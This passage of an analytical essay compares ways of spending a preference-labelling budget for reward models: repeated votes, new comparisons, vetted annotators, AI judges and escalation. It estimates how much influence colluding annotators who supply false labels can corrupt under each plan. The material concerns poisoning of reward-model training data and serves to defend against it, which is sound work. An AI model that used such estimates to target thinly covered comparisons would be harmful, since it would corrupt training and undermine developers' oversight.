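Prices per comparison for experts are harder to find. Digital Divide Data, an annotation vendor, says that general comparisons range from well under a dollar to several dollars, but says only that legal, medical and financial ones can cost substantially more. The recruiting company Pin, citing a 2025 article, says that expert contractors at Mercor earn an average of $95 an hour. At that rate, a comparison that takes five minutes costs about $8, as much as 16 ordinary labels at $0.50 each. Digital Divide Data and Pin both sell services in this market, so their figures are only a rough guide.

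Discarding comparisons raises the cost of each usable one. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), three PhD students judged every comparison, and the team dropped 15% because the answers conflicted, so each usable comparison needed about 3.5 labels instead of 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends discarding any pair with less than 70% agreement, which with three annotators means any pair without a unanimous vote. If 75% of people prefer the same response, that rule discards 56% of comparisons, and each usable one needs nearly seven labels.

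### One budget, three ways to spend it

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and pays $0.50 per label, the price *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses in its budgeting example. Colluders make up 10% of a large annotator pool and lie on every comparison they receive, while honest annotators never err. Suppose also that the most influential tenth of the comparisons carries half of the dataset's total influence. The result depends heavily on this last assumption.

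| Plan | Labels | Cost | Share of influence with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 10,000 | $5,000 | 10% |
| Five on the top tenth, one on the rest | 14,000 | $7,000 | 5.4% |
| Five on everything | 50,000 | $25,000 | 0.9% |

The second plan costs an extra $2,000 and removes 4.6 percentage points of corrupted influence, at about $440 a point. The third plan costs another $18,000 and removes another 4.6 points, at about $3,900 a point, because the other half of the influence is spread over nine times as many comparisons.

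The second plan can't get below 5%, however many votes the developer buys for the top tenth, because half the influence belongs to comparisons with one label each, and colluders supply 10% of those labels. Five votes on the top tenth already bring the total within 0.4 points of that floor, so a sixth or seventh would barely help. The developer can lower the floor only by buying several labels for more comparisons. If the next tenth carried another 20% of the influence, five labels on each of those comparisons would cost another $2,000 and bring the total down to 3.6%.

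Escalation makes both of the larger plans cheaper without changing the results. If the developer asks three annotators first and adds two more only when they disagree, a five-vote comparison takes about 3.5 labels on average, even if colluders target every such comparison. The second plan then costs about $6,300 and the third about $17,700.

The second plan buys less when influence is more evenly spread. The same $7,000 leaves 2.7% corrupted if the top tenth of comparisons carries 80% of the influence, 7.3% if it carries 30%, and 9.1% if it carries only its proportional 10%. Errors in the ranking also make the plan less effective, because a list that misses some of the most influential comparisons covers less of the total influence.

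Honest mistakes matter even more, and people are not very consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the comparisons were alike and each judgement was independent, that rate would mean a person picks their usual favourite about 80% of the time. The next table shows the three plans again at different levels of honest accuracy. The figures in brackets are the percentage points that collusion adds to honest mistakes.

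| Honest annotators who pick the better response | One label each | Five on the top tenth | Five on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0% (10.0) | 5.4% (5.4) | 0.9% (0.9) |
| 90% | 19.0% (9.0) | 12.0% (6.6) | 5.1% (4.2) |
| 80% | 28.0% (8.0) | 20.9% (8.0) | 13.8% (8.0) |
| 60% | 46.0% (6.0) | 44.3% (8.4) | 42.5% (10.8) |

When 80% of honest annotators agree, collecting five labels for every comparison halves the number of wrong labels, but collusion still adds 8 points under all three plans. The extra $20,000 corrects honest mistakes but doesn't reduce the effect of collusion. Below 80% agreement, extra votes increase that effect, so the money protects against collusion only when more than 80% of honest annotators agree.

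### Another label or a new comparison

The developer could spend the $2,000 on 4,000 new comparisons with one label each instead of protecting the top tenth. Colluders would supply a tenth of those labels too, so about 10% of the influence would still come from false labels, but the reward model would learn from 40% more comparisons. Most research on this trade-off covers classifiers of images, text or tables of measurements, with annotators who make honest mistakes.

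Lin and colleagues compared collecting one label per item with asking up to three, five or seven workers and stopping once one answer has a majority. They simulated workers with equal accuracy and independent errors, and found that three factors determine which approach produces the better classifier.

The first is how expressive the classifier is, meaning how complicated a pattern it can fit. Suppose a classifier has to learn from noisy labels that people over 65 count as senior citizens. If it can only set a single cut-off age, a few wrong labels hardly move the cut-off, and new examples near 65 are more useful than repeat labels on existing ones. A classifier that can split ages into any number of ranges will also fit the wrong labels, so correcting them matters more. In simulations with 500 labels and workers who were right 75% of the time, logistic regression did best with single labels,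 while decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with repeated ones.

The second factor is worker accuracy. Relabelling helps most when workers are moderately accurate, because perfect workers make no errors to correct, and a majority vote among workers who are nearly guessing is still close to a guess. For decision trees, the benefit of asking up to five or seven workers peaked when each was right about 65% of the time.

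The third factor is the budget. When workers were right 75% of the time, relabelling produced better decision trees until the budget reached about 60,000 labels. Above that, labelling each example once produced better trees. When workers were right 55% of the time, the switch came at about 4,000 labels. With enough examples, the classifier could learn the pattern despite the noise.

Lin and colleagues also trained logistic regression on 12 real datasets with simulated workers who were right 55% of the time. Relabelling did better only on the five datasets with at least 100 features.

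Reward models are deep networks, which are very expressive, and preference annotators are often moderately accurate. Both factors favour relabelling, but large budgets favour new comparisons.

Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022), in *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, found less support for relabelling. They simulated workers on three image datasets, two datasets for finding names and technical terms in text, and one of film reviews. On the first five, one label per item was best in almost every condition. They also found that repeated labels became relatively more useful as the budget grew, the opposite of Lin and colleagues' result. They attribute this to new examples adding little once a classifier has enough of them, so buying fewer does less harm. The two studies used different classifiers and budgets, so both trends may be real. Shimizu and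 Wakabayashi's test also put relabelling at a disadvantage, because the next option after one label was a fixed five, with no early stopping.

Their film-review experiment is the most relevant to reward models because it was the only one to start from a pretrained language model. Accuracy stayed roughly flat as the number of labels per review rose from 1 to 20, even though 20 labels each meant a twentieth as many reviews. If reward models behave similarly, repeated labels would barely reduce accuracy, and even modest protection against collusion could justify them. But sorting reviews into positive and negative is much easier than judging preferences across every topic that users raise, and a reward model probably needs more varied examples.

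### Choosing between them item by item

These studies used the same number of labels for every item, or the same stopping rule, and picked items at random. In their later paper on re-active learning, Lin, Mausam and Weld let the software choose each purchase. One of their methods, impact sampling, favours whichever label would change the classifier most, whether the item is old or new. That is close in spirit to ranking by influence, but it takes a great deal of computation. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, considered it too expensive for their image experiments and proposed a cheaper score for comparing old and new items. For an item that already has labels,

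score = (w_M·p_M + w̄/K + Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ) / (w_M + w̄ + Σⱼ wⱼ).

Here p_M is the classifier's probability for the current leading answer, pⱼ is the probability of that answer given annotator j's label, and K is the number of possible answers. The weights w_M and wⱼ reflect the estimated reliability of the classifier and each annotator, and w̄ is the average annotator's weight. The w̄/K term pulls the score towards that of a random guess when an item has few labels. For an unlabelled item, the sums over annotators drop out and p_M is the classifier's probability for the answer it rates most likely. The software then buys one more label for each of the lowest-scoring items.

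Suppose there are two possible answers, all weights are equal, annotators are right 80% of the time and the classifier is 70% confident about each of three items. An unlabelled item scores (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.60. An item whose only label agrees with the classifier scores (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67, and one whose only label contradicts it scores (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.53. The software would send the item with the contradicting label to an annotator first, then the unlabelled item, then the item with the agreeing label.

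Goh and Mueller tested the score on a table of robot sensor readings with simulated annotators and on photographs with real human labels. Selecting items with it produced more accurate classifiers than random selection and several standard active-learning methods. On the sensor data, they compared it with a method that could only label new items. The method that allowed relabelling did at least as well at every error rate, and they describe relabelling as vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. The two methods used different selection scores, so relabelling may not explain the whole difference.

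Neither experiment involved preferences or collusion, and the score would need changes before it could help with either. With two answers and equal weights, an item with five votes each way and an undecided classifier scores 0.5, the lowest score possible, so the software would keep buying labels for near-ties. It could also miss a lie on a thinly covered topic. If the classifier is undecided and the only label is false, the item scores 0.60, and the software would prefer any unlabelled item on which the classifier is less than 70% confident. A developer could fix the second problem by multiplying the remaining doubt (1 minus the score) by the comparison's influence and buying labels where the product is largest. The software would then buy even more labels for influential near-ties, so the developer would still have to cap the number of votes per comparison.

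The best evidence on preferences is indirect. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting dataset for *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced almost no improvement. With 290,000 checked pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. This suggests label quality can matter far more than quantity. The checking combined human work, AI judges and filtering by reward models, so these results don't show what several independent human votes would achieve.

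### New comparisons on the same topic

The developer can also buy new comparisons on the topic that needs protection. In the earlier example, only two comparisons concerned drug doses, and a false label on either moved the dose weight by about 2. If each label has a 10% chance of being false, the average shift from collusion is 0.4. Suppose the developer can afford eight more labels.

Four more votes on each of the two comparisons cut the average shift to about 0.03. Eight new dose comparisons with one label each leave it at 0.4, because each false label causes a smaller shift but there are more of them. The new comparisons do more to reduce the chance that at least half the topic's final labels are false. That chance is 1.7% with five votes on each of the original two comparisons, and 0.2% with ten comparisons labeled once each.

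So repeated votes are better at removing the colluders' effect on the scores, while new comparisons are better at stopping them from reversing the model's preference on the whole topic. New comparisons also teach the model about more than two dose questions. Shimizu and Wakabayashi make the related point that training is itself a kind of majority vote among similar examples. When a developer can easily write more prompts on an influential topic, new comparisons may be the better purchase. Repeated votes make more sense when suitable prompts are scarce or a particular answer has to be right.

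### Better annotators and cheaper ones

Vetting lowers the share of colluders among all annotators, so it helps even on comparisons with only one label. Suppose stricter checks double the price to $1 a label but cut the colluders' share from 10% to 2%. One label per comparison then costs $10,000 and, if honest annotators never err, leaves 2% of influence corrupted. Adding four more votes on each of the most influential tenth of comparisons raises the cost to $14,000 and lowers the corrupted share to 1.0%, almost as low as under the $25,000 plan. The 2% is hypothetical, because a developer can rarely measure how many colluders a check has kept out.

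Vetted teams also tend to be small. In a team of 20, each additional colluder raises the share of colluders by five percentage points, and people who work together can more easily agree to collude. A small team works better as one of several sources of votes than as the only one.

More careful work by the same people can also help. In an experiment on preference data for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the starting reward model averaged 71.0 points across the benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. Giving annotators AI-written notes on what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and giving them search engines and AI assistants as well raised it to 74.2. Better tools reduce honest mistakes, which makes it easier for a majority to outvote colluders. However, annotators who all consult the same assistant may share its errors.

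AI labels are by far the cheapest alternative. *Human or Synthetic?* puts the cost of an AI-written and AI-labelled comparison at one to two cents, including 32 votes from the same judge model. At equal cost, models trained on this data matched or beat those trained on human preferences. On helpfulness, human data overtook AI data for two of three models, but only at a budget of $13,000. On summarisation, human data never caught up. An AI judge evaluated the trained models, and the experiments didn't include an attack.

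A developer could use AI judges for the less influential nine-tenths of the comparisons and pay people to label only the most influential tenth. In the worked budget, that would cost about $2,700, and collusion would corrupt only 0.4% of the influence. The developer would have to accept the AI judges' errors on the comparisons that carry the other half of the influence. On the checked labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI judges without human guidance agreed with the final answer on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones, while people without AI tools agreed on 81% and 76%. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data is the reverse. *Human or Synthetic?* found that mixing the two sources usually did worse than using the better one alone, although it did not assign the human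 labels by influence.

### Delay

Extra votes also take time, and preference data goes out of date. Lambert's online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026; not the survey of the same title by Liu, Shi and Sun) explains that comparisons are most useful when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A typical contract runs six weeks with weekly deliveries, and Lambert considers one worth about $500,000 small. Collecting five labels for each comparison in the most influential tenth would add 40% to that bill, or about 25% with escalation.

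The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that pace, one label on each of 10,000 comparisons would take three to five weeks, the second plan five to seven, and five labels on each 17 to 25. After 17 weeks or more, the responses would come from an old model. Large crowds are faster. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that crowdworkers labelled about 2,000 short texts three times each within two days, for £0.41 per text, while students took several weeks.

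If labels arrive in weekly batches, asking one annotator at a time takes three to five weeks to reach a majority of five. Asking three and then two takes one or two weeks and uses only slightly more labels. Asking all five at once takes one week but uses five labels even when the first three would have agreed. Lambert expects developers to throw away more of the early batches because of quality problems, so money for extra votes is better spent once the instructions have settled.

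The choice is harder in online training, where systems like that of Asghari and colleagues update the model continually as labels arrive. If the developer holds influential comparisons back until all their annotators have voted, the model trains without some of its most useful data in the meantime. If the developer uses the first label immediately, a dishonest one can affect both the language model and the choice of later comparisons before other annotators outvote it. Correcting the reward model afterwards doesn't undo what the language model has already learned from the wrong scores. Holding back a tenth of the comparisons probably does less harm when a fast crowd can label them in a day or two. If a small expert team needs weeks, the developer may do better to train on provisional labels at reduced weight and keep an earlier copy of the language model to restore if the vote overturns them.
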